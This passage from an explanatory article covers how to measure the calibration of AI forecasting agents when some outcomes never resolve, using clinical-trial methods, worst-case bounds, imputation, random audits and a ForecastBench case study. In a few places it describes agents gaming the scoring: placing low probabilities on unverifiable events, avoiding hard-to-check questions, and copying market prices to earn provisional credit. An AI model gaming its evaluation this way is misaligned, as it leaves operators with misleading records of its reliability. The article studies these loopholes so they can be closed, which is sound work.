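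| Composite | Make the interruption part of the outcome, for example as a failure | Count it as "did not win on Saturday" | Count it as "not confirmed by June 30" |
| While on treatment | Use what happened before the interruption | Compare the score at 80 minutes with a forecast for that moment | Compare the last successful check with a forecast for that date |
| Principal stratum | Study only patients who would not have the interruption | Study only matches that no storm would stop | Study only predictions whose outcome the script would find either way |

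The treatment policy strategy suits most expired predictions. It also suits predictions that a judge is tempted to void because something unexpected happened, as long as the question still has an answer. Operators can't foresee every development, which is another reason to make this strategy the default. EIWG's *Questions to ICH E9 WG* (2025), a list of unsettled points about the guideline, records some statisticians' view that only this strategy can cover events nobody anticipated. With the other four, researchers have to name the event first.

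A hypothetical strategy needs a precise scenario. The FDA warns that "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication wasn't available or that the patient didn't need it. "If the agent had not hit the step limit" is just as vague, because it could mean ten more steps or unlimited steps. Raghu and colleagues tested one such scenario by resuming stopped runs, which is much better than guessing. The football match can't be resumed, so a hypothetical score for it would be only as reliable as someone's estimate.

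Composite strategies work when the interruption is a bad result for the person who relied on the forecast. Akl and colleagues mention a heart transplant trial whose investigators counted losing touch with a patient as part of the main outcome, along with death and illness. A run that hits the step limit is similar, because the customer doesn't get the shoes. A crashed lookup script is different, because the supplier who relied on the shipping forecast doesn't care whether the script ran. The operator also has to tell the agent about a composite rule beforehand, because "the route will restart" and "a script will confirm that the route restarted" call for different probabilities.

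The while-on-treatment strategy requires forecasts for intermediate dates, which few agents would give for the 80th minute of a football match.

### Why the resolved predictions are not a principal stratum

The guideline distinguishes patients who would have an interruption from patients who actually had one. The resolved-only score selects predictions by whether they were actually interrupted, so it isn't a principal stratum strategy, though it may look like one. The distinction changes the answer in the running example.

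Suppose the script would find the outcomes of 40 of the 100 predictions whether or not they came true. For another 50, it would find the outcome only if the prediction came true, and it would never find the outcomes of the last 10. Suppose also that 60% of each group come true.

| The script finds the outcome | Come true | Do not | Resolve as true | Resolve as false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either way | 24 | 16 | 24 | 16 |
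| Only if true | 30 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Never | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | 54 | 16 |

The 40 predictions in the top row form the principal stratum, and 60% of them come true, which matches the full record. The resolved-only score is a misleading 77% because it also includes 30 successes on questions where a failure would have gone unrecorded.

An operator can get close to the top row by marking, before the agent makes any forecasts, the questions whose source will report the outcome whether it is yes or no. A central bank announces its decision whether or not it cuts rates, but companies seldom announce that they aren't merging. A score on the marked questions would be fair for questions of that kind, but it might not describe the agent's merger forecasts, which could be worse.

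### Where the analogy with trials breaks down

Intention to treat is mainly meant to protect a comparison between randomised groups, and a single agent's record has no such groups. The reason to keep every prediction is instead that people used all 100 forecasts before anyone knew which would resolve, so a score meant to guide them should describe all 100. The FDA considers the guideline's principles applicable to trials with only one group, which supports at least defining the target first.

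Giving two agents the same questions allows a comparison, but it doesn't restore the protection that trials have. In the running example, an agent that says 60% has a better Brier score over the full record than one that says 80%, but a worse score on the 70 resolved predictions. Both agents are missing the same outcomes, but leaving those outcomes out raises the observed frequency toward the overconfident agent's 80%.

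Agents can also choose which questions to predict, whereas patients don't choose trials knowing how they will do. A fixed denominator covers only the questions the agent chose, so the operator also needs to count the ones it skipped.

Some predictions, like the one about the cancelled match, have no outcome. An evaluator should keep them in the record and the published counts but leave them out of the average.

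Operators can often recover missing outcomes more easily than clinical researchers can. If a patient refuses to come back, researchers have to accept it. But an operator doesn't need a shipping line's consent to check whether it restarted a route, and the answer will often still be available a year later. Much of the data that looks missing from a prediction record can therefore still be collected.

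### What to log at the time of the forecast

Trial researchers publish their plans in advance, and the reason is partly that they have been caught departing from them. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (2025) describes important discrepancies between the outcomes that researchers registered and those they later published, often in favour of significant results. An operator can prevent the equivalent by fixing these entries when the agent makes the forecast:

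- The exact question, the probability, and the date and time. If the agent changes its mind, the new forecast gets a new line and the old one stays.
- The deadline and the date on which the prediction enters the score. For events that could happen at any time, the log should also have probabilities for some intermediate dates.
- The source that will settle the question, what will count as "no", and a substitute source in case the first disappears.
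- Any condition, and each reason for which a judge may void the prediction.
- How the score will treat foreseeable interruptions, such as a step limit or a cancelled event.
- Who chose the question, and which other questions the agent could have answered.
- The topic, the version of the agent and, for forecasts about its own work, a log of the run. An analyst will need these to compare resolved predictions with unresolved ones.

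The judge should see the question and the evidence but not the probability. In 161 of the 235 trials that Akl and colleagues reviewed, the people classifying outcomes definitely or probably didn't know which treatment a patient had received. An agent that writes "the merger will go ahead" reveals which side it favours, even if the probability is hidden. Storing every prediction as a neutral question ("Will the merger go ahead by June 30?") helps, as long as the agent also logs events it considers unlikely. Otherwise the judge can guess that the agent expects every event it logs.

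### Permitted status changes

Once the forecast is in the log, its status can change only in certain ways:

| Change | When it is allowed | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|
| Pending to true or false | When the named source settles the question, though the score waits for the deadline | Source and date |
| Pending to expired | Automatically, when the deadline passes without an outcome | Date of the last search |
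| Expired to true or false | At any later time | Source, date and who searched |
| Expired to ambiguous | After a search, if the evidence conflicts | The judge's reason, written without seeing the probability |
| Expired to unmeasurable | After a search, if no available source could show the outcome | Sources tried |
| Pending or expired to void | Only for a reason listed at the time of the forecast | The reason and the name of the judge |
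| Ambiguous or unmeasurable to true or false | If better evidence appears | The new evidence |
| True to false, or false to true | To correct a mistake | Both entries, and how somebody found the mistake |

The reason an outcome is missing matters as much as its label. The FDA points out that a patient recorded as "lost to follow-up" may have stopped treatment because it wasn't working. Similarly, a prediction may be labeled "expired" because a script crashed, a search found nothing or a judge preferred not to rule. Of these causes, only the crash is likely to be unrelated to the outcome.

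Under the table's rules, a prediction marked "false" cannot be changed to "void". If somebody finds a real defect after the outcome is known, such as a broken test in a coding task, the operator can publish a second score, but it must exclude every prediction with that defect, including those that came true. The original score should stay beside it.

A status must also exist for each way a prediction can end, unlike on the platform AITRAP, which had none for a refuted claim.

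### A flow count for the 100 predictions

Medical journals ask researchers to account for every patient in a trial. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the current standard, with a checklist of 30 items and a flow diagram. Researchers must report, among other things, who is in each analysis, how they handled missing data, and how many patients they lost or excluded and why.

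The CONSORT (2025) flow diagram adapts easily to predictions. Below, the middle column gives the wording of its boxes, and the right-hand column fills them in for the running example of 70 resolved and 30 unresolved predictions, all past their deadlines. The other details are invented for illustration.

| Prediction record | Box in the trial diagram | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Questions considered | Assessed for eligibility | 120 |
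| Left out before any forecast | Excluded | 20 (8 had no source that could settle them, the agent declined 9, and it gave no readable probability for 3) |
| Forecasts logged | Randomised | 100 |
| Not yet due | No equivalent | 0 |
| Due, but without an outcome | Lost to follow-up for primary outcome | 30 (22 expired, 5 ambiguous, 3 unmeasurable) |
| Void under a rule set in advance | Excluded from analysis | 0 |
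| Resolved and scored | Analysed for primary outcome | 70 (54 true, 16 false) |

The rows below "Forecasts logged" must add up to 100, so the total will fall short if a prediction is left out. An operator with forecasts at many probabilities should publish separate counts for each probability group, because the rate of missing outcomes can be low overall but high among, say, the 90% forecasts.

Some evidence suggests that reporting rules of this kind work. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, in which trial reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT covered 25 of 27 checklist items more completely than reports in other journals. The journals may differ in other ways, so the endorsement may not be the cause. Including the diagram also doesn't guarantee complete reporting. Akl and colleagues found the diagram in 189 of their 235 trials, but 23 of those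 diagrams gave no information about loss to follow-up. Of the 204 trials that reported whether they had lost patients, only 15 discussed what the losses might mean for the result.

For that reason, the operator should print the counts on the same line as the score: "Brier score 0.177 on 70 of 100 due predictions; 30 have no outcome." The score still overstates the agent's performance, but a reader who also sees the 16 known misses can tell that nearly twice as many predictions have no outcome.

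## What can be calculated when outcomes stay missing?

An operator can warn readers by printing the number of missing outcomes beside a score. That number doesn't show how far off the score could be, but the operator can calculate this too. Some methods require no assumptions about the missing outcomes and give a wide range. Others give a single figure whose accuracy depends on an assumption about those outcomes. We can check each method on the running example because we know that 60 of the 100 forecasts at 80% came true, including 6 of the 30 that never resolved.

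### Worst-case bounds

Of the 70 resolved predictions, 54 came true. If none of the other 30 did, the observed frequency for all 100 is 54%, and if all of them did, it is 84%. The true figure must lie in that range, regardless of why the outcomes are missing. The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this kind around 1990 to show what can be concluded from data without further assumptions.

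The Brier score works the same way. The squared errors of the 70 resolved predictions add up to 12.4. Each unresolved prediction adds 0.04 if it came true and 0.64 if it didn't, so the score for all 100 is between 0.136 and 0.316. For a group of forecasts at probability $p$ with a share $m$ of outcomes missing, the widths of the two ranges are

$$\text{frequency: } m \qquad\qquad \text{Brier score: } m\,|1-2p|$$

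A 50% forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so its score is known even if the outcome is missing. A missing outcome makes the score most uncertain when the forecast is near 0% or 100%.

The agent's 80% lies inside this range, so the bounds don't show whether it is overconfident. If it had said 90% about the same events, they would show overconfidence, because at most 84% of the events happened. Bounds are also informative when few outcomes are missing. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) started with 292 questions written by agents, released 254, discarded 31 and left 7 unresolved. Adding back the 7 unresolved questions could change the share of events that happened by at most 2.7 percentage points. Adding back the 31 discarded questions too could change it by up to 13 points, so the reasons for discarding questions matter more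 than the 7 missing outcomes.

Dervovic and Cashmore considered bounds for classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two groups. They assumed first that the classifier was right about every case with a missing label, and then that it was wrong about every one. With 10%, 20% or 30% of labels missing, they judged the resulting ranges "clearly too loose to be of use to a practitioner". That judgment is fair for a practitioner choosing between two classifiers that differ by two points. But for accuracy, the width of the range equals the share of labels missing, so a narrower range requires more data or an assumption.

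If a script resolves merger predictions by searching for news, it is reasonable to assume that true predictions are at least as likely to resolve as false ones. Under that assumption, the unresolved predictions came true no more often than the resolved ones, so the upper limit falls from 84% to 77%.

Comparing two agents on the same questions also gives narrower bounds, because each missing outcome affects both agents. Suppose a second agent said 60% about all 100 events, which puts its Brier score between 0.192 and 0.252. If both agents are scored on the same outcomes, the 80% agent could be anywhere from 0.056 better to 0.064 worse. Subtracting one agent's range from the other's gives a range twice as wide, from 0.116 better to 0.124 worse, because it allows the same 30 events to happen for one agent and not for the other.

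### The tipping point

In a tipping-point analysis, the analyst works out how the missing outcomes would have to turn out for a conclusion to change, and then judges whether that is plausible. For exactly 80% of the agent's predictions to have come true, 26 of the 30 unresolved ones must have done so. Other claims about the agent have lower tipping points:

| Claim | Unresolved predictions that must have come true |
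|---|---|
| 80% of all the predictions came true | 26 of 30 |
| The shortfall from 80% is small enough to be chance | About 18 or more |
| The agent has a better Brier score than one that says 60% about everything | 17 or more |
| The agent has a better Brier score than one that says 50% about everything | 12 or more |

Only 6 of the unresolved predictions came true, so all four claims are false. An operator who doesn't know that can still judge whether the first is plausible. It requires 87% of the unresolved predictions to have come true, compared with 77% of the resolved ones. That is hard to believe for mergers but easier for ceasefires, where successes tend to go unreported more than failures.

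When a record contains forecasts at many probabilities, it matters which of the unresolved ones came true as well as how many. The analyst can then vary a single number, $\delta$, that links resolved and unresolved predictions with the same stated probability:

$$\frac{q_{\text{unresolved}}}{1-q_{\text{unresolved}}}=\delta\times\frac{q_{\text{resolved}}}{1-q_{\text{resolved}}}$$

If $\delta$ is 1, excluding unresolved predictions does not distort measured calibration. In the running example, the odds of success among resolved predictions are 54 to 16. For 80% of all predictions to have come true, $\delta$ would have to be about 1.9, but its true value is 0.07. The ratios that Akl and colleagues applied to patients lost from clinical trials serve the same purpose, though they multiply the rate of bad outcomes rather than the odds of success.

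The usefulness of a tipping point depends on how well analysts can argue about whether it is plausible. Two analysts who agree on the figure of 26 can still disagree about its plausibility, but they know that this is where they disagree.

### Filling in the gaps

Many analysts prefer to fill in each missing outcome with a likely value, which statisticians call imputation. The result depends almost entirely on the value they choose:

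| Chance of success given to each unresolved prediction | Successes added | Frequency for all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (count as a failure) | 0 | 54% |
| 50% (no information) | 15 | 69% |
| 77% (the frequency among resolved predictions) | 23 | 77% |
| 80% (the agent's own forecast) | 24 | 78% |
| 100% (count as a success) | 30 | 84% |
| 20% (the truth) | 6 | 60% |

Filling in missing outcomes at the frequency observed among resolved predictions leaves that frequency unchanged, but it may make the result look more certain. A frequency of 77% has a margin of error of about 10 points with 70 outcomes and about 8 with 100. An analyst who treats the filled-in outcomes as real would therefore report a margin about two points narrower without having any new information.

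Filling in missing outcomes with the agent's own forecasts is worse, because it assumes the forecasts are calibrated, which is what the analyst is trying to test. Each filled-in prediction has a calibration gap of zero, so the measured gap is multiplied by the share of predictions that resolved, which here shrinks it from −2.9 points to −2.0. If only one prediction in ten had resolved, filling in the rest would remove nine-tenths of the measured gap.

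The distortion in the Brier score depends on how the analyst fills in the missing outcomes. Drawing each outcome at random, with an 80% chance of success, gives an average score of 0.172. Entering 0.8 as each outcome gives the 30 unresolved forecasts a squared error of zero and an overall score of 0.124. No set of real outcomes could produce that score, because even the best case gives 0.136.

### Multiple imputation and its tests

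Dervovic and Cashmore use a more careful version called multiple imputation. For each case with a missing label, they estimate the probability that the label is positive. They then draw each missing label at random using its estimated probability, calculate the performance measure on the completed data, and repeat these two steps many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the measure is. They prove that for several common measures the results are close to normally distributed, so an analyst can calculate the spread without random draws.

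The probabilities come from the classifier under evaluation, after a rescaling step that matches its scores to observed frequencies. To test the method, the researchers trained classifiers on six public datasets, covering subjects such as bank marketing and credit risk, and hid up to 30% of the test labels. With 30% hidden at random, they estimated accuracy with these average errors:

| Treatment of the hidden labels | Average error in accuracy |
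|---|---|
| Multiple imputation with rescaled scores | 0.8 points |
| Leave the cases out | 1.2 points |
| Multiple imputation with the overall positive rate | 3.6 points |
| Multiple imputation with 50% for every case | 7.5 points |

Excluding cases that are hidden at random causes no bias. Imputing their outcomes can still give a better estimate, because the classifier's score for a hidden case provides some information about it. But imputing with crude probabilities made the estimate much worse than excluding the cases did.

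The researchers also chose which cases to hide by their true labels, so that between 10% and 90% of the hidden cases were positive. Every method then did worse. Imputation with rescaled scores usually kept an advantage, though a smaller one, but leaving the hidden cases out worked better for recall (the share of positive cases that the classifier identifies). When few of the hidden cases were positive, the rescaled scores overestimated the number of positives.

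The running example has the same problem. An operator who rescaled the agent's forecasts to match resolved outcomes would give each unresolved prediction a 77% chance of success. Repeatedly drawing the missing outcomes at that rate would produce overall success rates between about 73% and 82%, well above the true 60%. The range covers only the uncertainty that remains after assuming the 77% rate, which is 57 points too high for the unresolved predictions.

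Dervovic and Cashmore prove that their method tolerates random errors in the estimated probabilities, provided those probabilities are right on average for the cases with missing labels. In their tests, they fitted the rescaling step on a separate dataset with every label present. An operator whose outcomes go missing selectively has no such dataset unless someone investigates a sample of the unresolved cases. The tests cover measures such as accuracy and recall, not calibration. Using the agent's own uncorrected probabilities to estimate its calibration would be circular.

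### Counting every unresolved prediction as a failure

Some operators estimate nothing and count a prediction as false unless someone shows that it came true. In the running example, this gives 54% and a Brier score of 0.316, the pessimistic ends of the worst-case ranges. The rule prevents an agent from improving its record by making a confident prediction and hoping nobody finds out that it failed.

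But the rule penalises agents for working on questions that are hard to verify. Suppose two agents are perfectly calibrated at 80%. One forecasts central bank decisions, all of which resolve. The other forecasts deals between private companies, and 30% of its outcomes are lost at random. Counting the lost outcomes as failures lowers the second agent's measured success rate to 56%, so it looks overconfident by 24 points. If agents can choose their questions, they will learn to avoid private companies.

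The penalty also depends on how the prediction is worded. If an agent gives an 80% chance that two companies will merge, and the prediction never resolves and counts as false, its squared error is 0.64. If it had expressed the same belief as a 20% chance that they won't merge, "false" would mean that they did, and its error would be 0.04. An agent can exploit this by giving low probabilities to events nobody can check, since each forecast of 5% would add an error of only 0.0025.

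An operator could close that loophole by always counting an unresolved prediction against the side the agent favoured. This rule would push the agent's forecasts toward 50%, the forecast that loses least when a prediction stays unresolved. Assuming that an unresolved event did not happen works best when a source reliably lists every event that did, such as a public register of completed mergers.

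### Weighting by the chance of being resolved

The weights that correct for early outcomes can also correct for other gaps in a record. Each resolved prediction again counts in inverse proportion to its chance of resolving, $\pi_i$, so the estimated frequency is

$$\hat q=\frac{\sum_i r_i\,y_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i r_i/\pi_i}$$

Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Dates alone no longer determine $\pi_i$, so the operator has to estimate it from whatever the record includes, such as the topic, the source and the length of the forecast.

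The following table shows two ways the running example could have arisen. In both, 60 of the 100 predictions came true, and 54 true and 16 false predictions resolved.

| | Topic | Forecasts | Came true | Resolved true / false | Weight | Weighted true / false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record A | Listed companies | 60 | 52 | 52 / 8 | 1 | 52 / 8 |
| Record A | Private companies | 40 | 8 | 2 / 8 | 4 | 8 / 32 |
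| Record B | Listed companies | 50 | 40 | 39 / 6 | 1.1 | 43 / 7 |
| Record B | Private companies | 50 | 20 | 15 / 10 | 2 | 30 / 20 |

In record A, a forecast's topic affects whether it resolves, but within each topic true and false predictions are equally likely to resolve. Weighting therefore gives the right answer, 60%. In record B, the script also finds successes more easily than failures within each topic. Among private companies, for example, 15 of 20 true predictions resolve but only 10 of 30 false ones. Weighting lowers the estimate from 77% to 73% by correcting for the difference between topics, but it can't correct for the difference between true and false predictions within a topic. The operator can't see the "came true" column or anything else that would show which kind of record this is.

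Weighting works only if the record includes everything that affects both whether a prediction resolves and whether it succeeds, for unresolved predictions as well as resolved ones. Each kind of prediction also needs a reasonable chance of being scored, as with the weighted random checks described earlier.

### ForecastBench as a working case

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark for AI forecasters, has had to deal publicly with missing forecasts and missing outcomes. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that each round has 250 "market questions" from forecasting platforms and 250 "dataset questions" generated from sources such as economic statistics. Some questions take years to settle, such as a market question about whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

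If an agent skips a question, its forecast is missing, but the outcome may still be known. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) originally filled in missing forecasts with 50% on dataset questions and with the crowd's forecast on market questions. They acknowledged that some might find the market rule too generous. Under that rule, an agent that forecast worse than the crowd would have scored better by leaving market questions blank.

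In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed ForecastBench's public code and data as of August 11, 2026, and found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored significantly worse than the market price. According to Dominus, the benchmark by then filled missing forecasts with 50% and required models to answer at least 95% of questions to appear on the leaderboard. A 50% forecast always gets a Brier score of 0.25, and an honest forecast never has a worse expected score, so an agent can't expect to improve its raw score by skipping a question. With 95% coverage, the filled-in forecasts also can't change the score much. If an agent averages 0.10 on the questions it answers, skipping one in twenty worsens its score to about 0.108.

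*Handling missing forecasts*, a guide to software for scoring forecasts, warns that averaging models' scores over different sets of questions can mislead. It suggests either keeping only questions that enough models answered or filling in the missing scores. Neither remedy supplies an outcome for a question that hasn't resolved.

For unresolved market questions, Karger and colleagues used the crowd's forecast from the previous day as a provisional outcome. If an agent had forecast 80% and the crowd's forecast was now 20%, the agent's provisional error was (0.8 − 0.2)² = 0.36. They reasoned that crowd forecasts move toward the truth as the resolution date approaches.

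An outside forecast like this is a better guide than the agent's own probability, because it can disagree with the agent. But the provisional error is too low. If the crowd's forecast $c$ is the correct probability, an agent that said $p$ will on average end up with an error of

$$(p-c)^2+c(1-c)$$

The provisional score includes only the first term. Suppose the 30 unresolved predictions in the running example are still trading at 20% each. Provisional scoring gives an overall Brier score of 0.232, and adding the missing 0.16 for each open question raises it to the true 0.280. The missing term is the same for every agent that answers the same question, so omitting it doesn't favour any of them on average, but it does make an agent with many open questions look better than one whose questions have mostly resolved. Provisional scoring also doesn't work for expired or ambiguous predictions, because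 they have no live market price.

Provisional scoring also rewards an agent for copying the market price, since a forecast close to that price gets an error near zero until the question resolves. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its instructions, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

ForecastBench seems to have stopped counting open questions. In July 2024, superforecasters answered a set that included 90 market questions, of which 57 had resolved by August 2026. Dominus reproduced their published market score, 75.6, from the 57 resolved questions alone. The calculation starts with their Brier score minus the market's on the same questions, 0.0830 − 0.1003 = −0.0173. It adds back the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of resolved questions, 0.0769, and converts the result to a scale on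 which 100 is perfect:

$$100\times\left(1-\sqrt{0.0769-0.0173}\right)\approx 75.6$$

More than a third of the superforecasters' market questions were still missing from their score two years after they answered them. Their average advantage of 0.0173 over the market on 57 questions would disappear if they did 0.030 worse than the market, on average, on the other 33. Because the old forecasts and prices are public, anyone could calculate worst-case bounds for those 33. The bounds would be tight wherever the superforecasters stayed close to the market price. For example, if they said 35% and the market said 30%, they could gain at most 0.068 on the market and lose at most 0.033.

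Subtracting the market's score adjusts for how hard the resolved questions were, but it doesn't make them representative. Early outcomes are still mostly "yes", which favours whichever forecaster gave the higher probability. The pool also changes as more questions resolve. Dominus found that the superforecasters' published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6 in four months, although their forecasts and advantage over the market hadn't changed. The market's average Brier score over the pool had risen by 37%, which lowered everyone's converted score.

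New entrants' scores depend even more on questions that resolve quickly. According to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, a model joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submission. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that, of about 500 questions in each of two rounds from autumn 2025, roughly 200 dataset questions but only 100 market questions had resolved by April 10, 2026. The study compared its methods on the same 200 resolved questions from each round, half of them market questions. The comparison is fair for those questions, but the result may not hold for the 150 or so market questions still open in each round.

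Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* similarly criticises the benchmark because its resolved questions are mostly short-term and mostly dataset questions. It reports that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. Small samples alone could explain that change, and Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) argues that early rankings on that leaderboard are fairly stable, but warns that results may shift as more questions resolve.

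ForecastBench's rules for missing forecasts and for open questions both appear to have changed since the benchmark began, so comparing scores from different years requires checking the rules that applied on each date.

### Checking a random sample

All the methods so far use only information the operator already has. The operator can learn much more by choosing some unresolved predictions at random and finding out what happened. In 1946, survey statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz similarly proposed interviewing a random sample of the people who didn't return mailed questionnaires.

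In the running example, checking ten of the 30 unresolved predictions and finding two true ones brings the estimate back to 60%, as shown earlier. To see how precise such an estimate is, let $N$ be the number of due predictions, $T$ the number known to be true before the check, $M$ the number unresolved, $m$ the number checked and $h$ the share of those that came true. The estimate and its standard error are

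$$\hat q=\frac{T+Mh}{N},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{M}{N}\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{m}\cdot\frac{M-m}{M-1}}$$

With ten checks the standard error is about 3 points, so the estimate is 60%, plus or minus 6 points. The operator would get an estimate between 57% and 63% about 86% of the time. The margin would be 10 points with five checks and 3 points with 20.

That margin covers only uncertainty about what happened to these 100 predictions. The margin for how well the agent forecasts in general is wider, about 11 points, because the 100 events are themselves a sample. Even then, the 60% estimate is clearly below the 80% the agent stated.

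The sample has to be random. If the checker picks the predictions that look easiest to settle, the sample will contain too many successes, for the same reason the original record did. The operator should draw the sample before anyone searches for outcomes.

Some sampled predictions will be impossible to settle. Replacing them with easier ones would bring back the bias, so the operator should apply worst-case bounds to them. Suppose that of the ten checked, two came true, six didn't and two can't be settled. Each of the ten stands for three predictions, so the estimate runs from 60% if neither unsettled prediction came true to 66% if both did, before allowing for sampling error. That range is still much narrower than the original 54% to 84%. The operator should exclude sampled predictions that have no outcome at all from the average.

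Very small samples can also make an estimate look more certain than it is. If none of the ten had come true, the formula would give an estimate of 54% with a margin of zero. But even if six of the 30 predictions were true, a random ten would miss all six about 7% of the time. An operator with so few checks should use an exact calculation based on the possible samples. Splitting ten checks among several probability groups leaves even fewer for each, so it may be better to concentrate on the groups with the widest bounds or those whose forecasts people rely on most.

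The number of missing outcomes that need checking depends very little on the size of the record. Vyborov's agents had 22,609 unresolved predictions, 23.5% of the total. If all of them were past their deadlines, the worst-case range for the observed frequency would be 23.5 points wide, and checking a random 400 would reduce the uncertainty to about 1.2 points either way. At 15 minutes each, the longest that resolving a Metaculus question should normally take, this would require 100 hours. Halving that margin would take four times as many checks, so the first few hundred are by far the most useful.

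The operator can also use the results of the check to correct later records. In the running example, the check suggests that about 90% of true predictions and 40% of false ones resolve on their own. If 77% of the resolved forecasts among the next hundred similar ones are again true, the operator can divide the odds by 0.9/0.4 to estimate that 60% of all hundred are true, without another check. This works only while the script, the sources and the kinds of question stay the same, so the operator should repeat the check from time to time.

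### A specimen report

The specimen below covers 200 due predictions. The running example supplies 100 of them, and the other 100 are the 30% forecasts from the earlier example with two groups. Of those 100 forecasts at 30%, 30 came true, but only 30 resolved. The operator has checked 10 unresolved predictions at 80% and 20 at 30%. The results of these checks match what would be expected on average.

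| | 80% forecasts | 30% forecasts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Resolved without a check | 70 (70%) | 30 (30%) | 100 (50%) |
| True / false among those | 54 / 16 | 9 / 21 | 63 / 37 |
| Frequency, resolved only | 77% | 30% | 63% |
| Frequency, worst-case range | 54–84% | 9–79% | 32–82% |
| Unresolved predictions checked at random | 10 (2 true) | 20 (6 true) | 30 (8 true) |
| **Frequency, audited estimate** | **60% ± 6** | **30% ± 12** | **45% ± 7** |
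| Brier score, resolved only | 0.177 | 0.210 | 0.187 |
| Brier score, worst-case range | 0.136–0.316 | 0.126–0.406 | 0.131–0.361 |
| **Brier score, audited estimate** | **0.280 ± 0.038** | **0.210 ± 0.049** | **0.245 ± 0.031** |

*Margins are two standard errors and cover only the sampling of unresolved predictions. The worst-case ranges use the outcomes known before the check. All 30 sampled predictions could be settled.*

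On resolved predictions alone, the agent's overall Brier score of 0.187 looks much better than the 0.25 it would get by saying 50% every time. The audited estimate of 0.245 is barely better than 0.25, and its margin of error includes 0.25. The score for the 80% forecasts was far more misleading than the score for the 30% forecasts, even though a much larger share of the 80% forecasts resolved. Only 30% of the forecasts that gave a 30% probability resolved, but those happened to be representative, so judging by coverage alone would have meant blaming the wrong group for the distortion.
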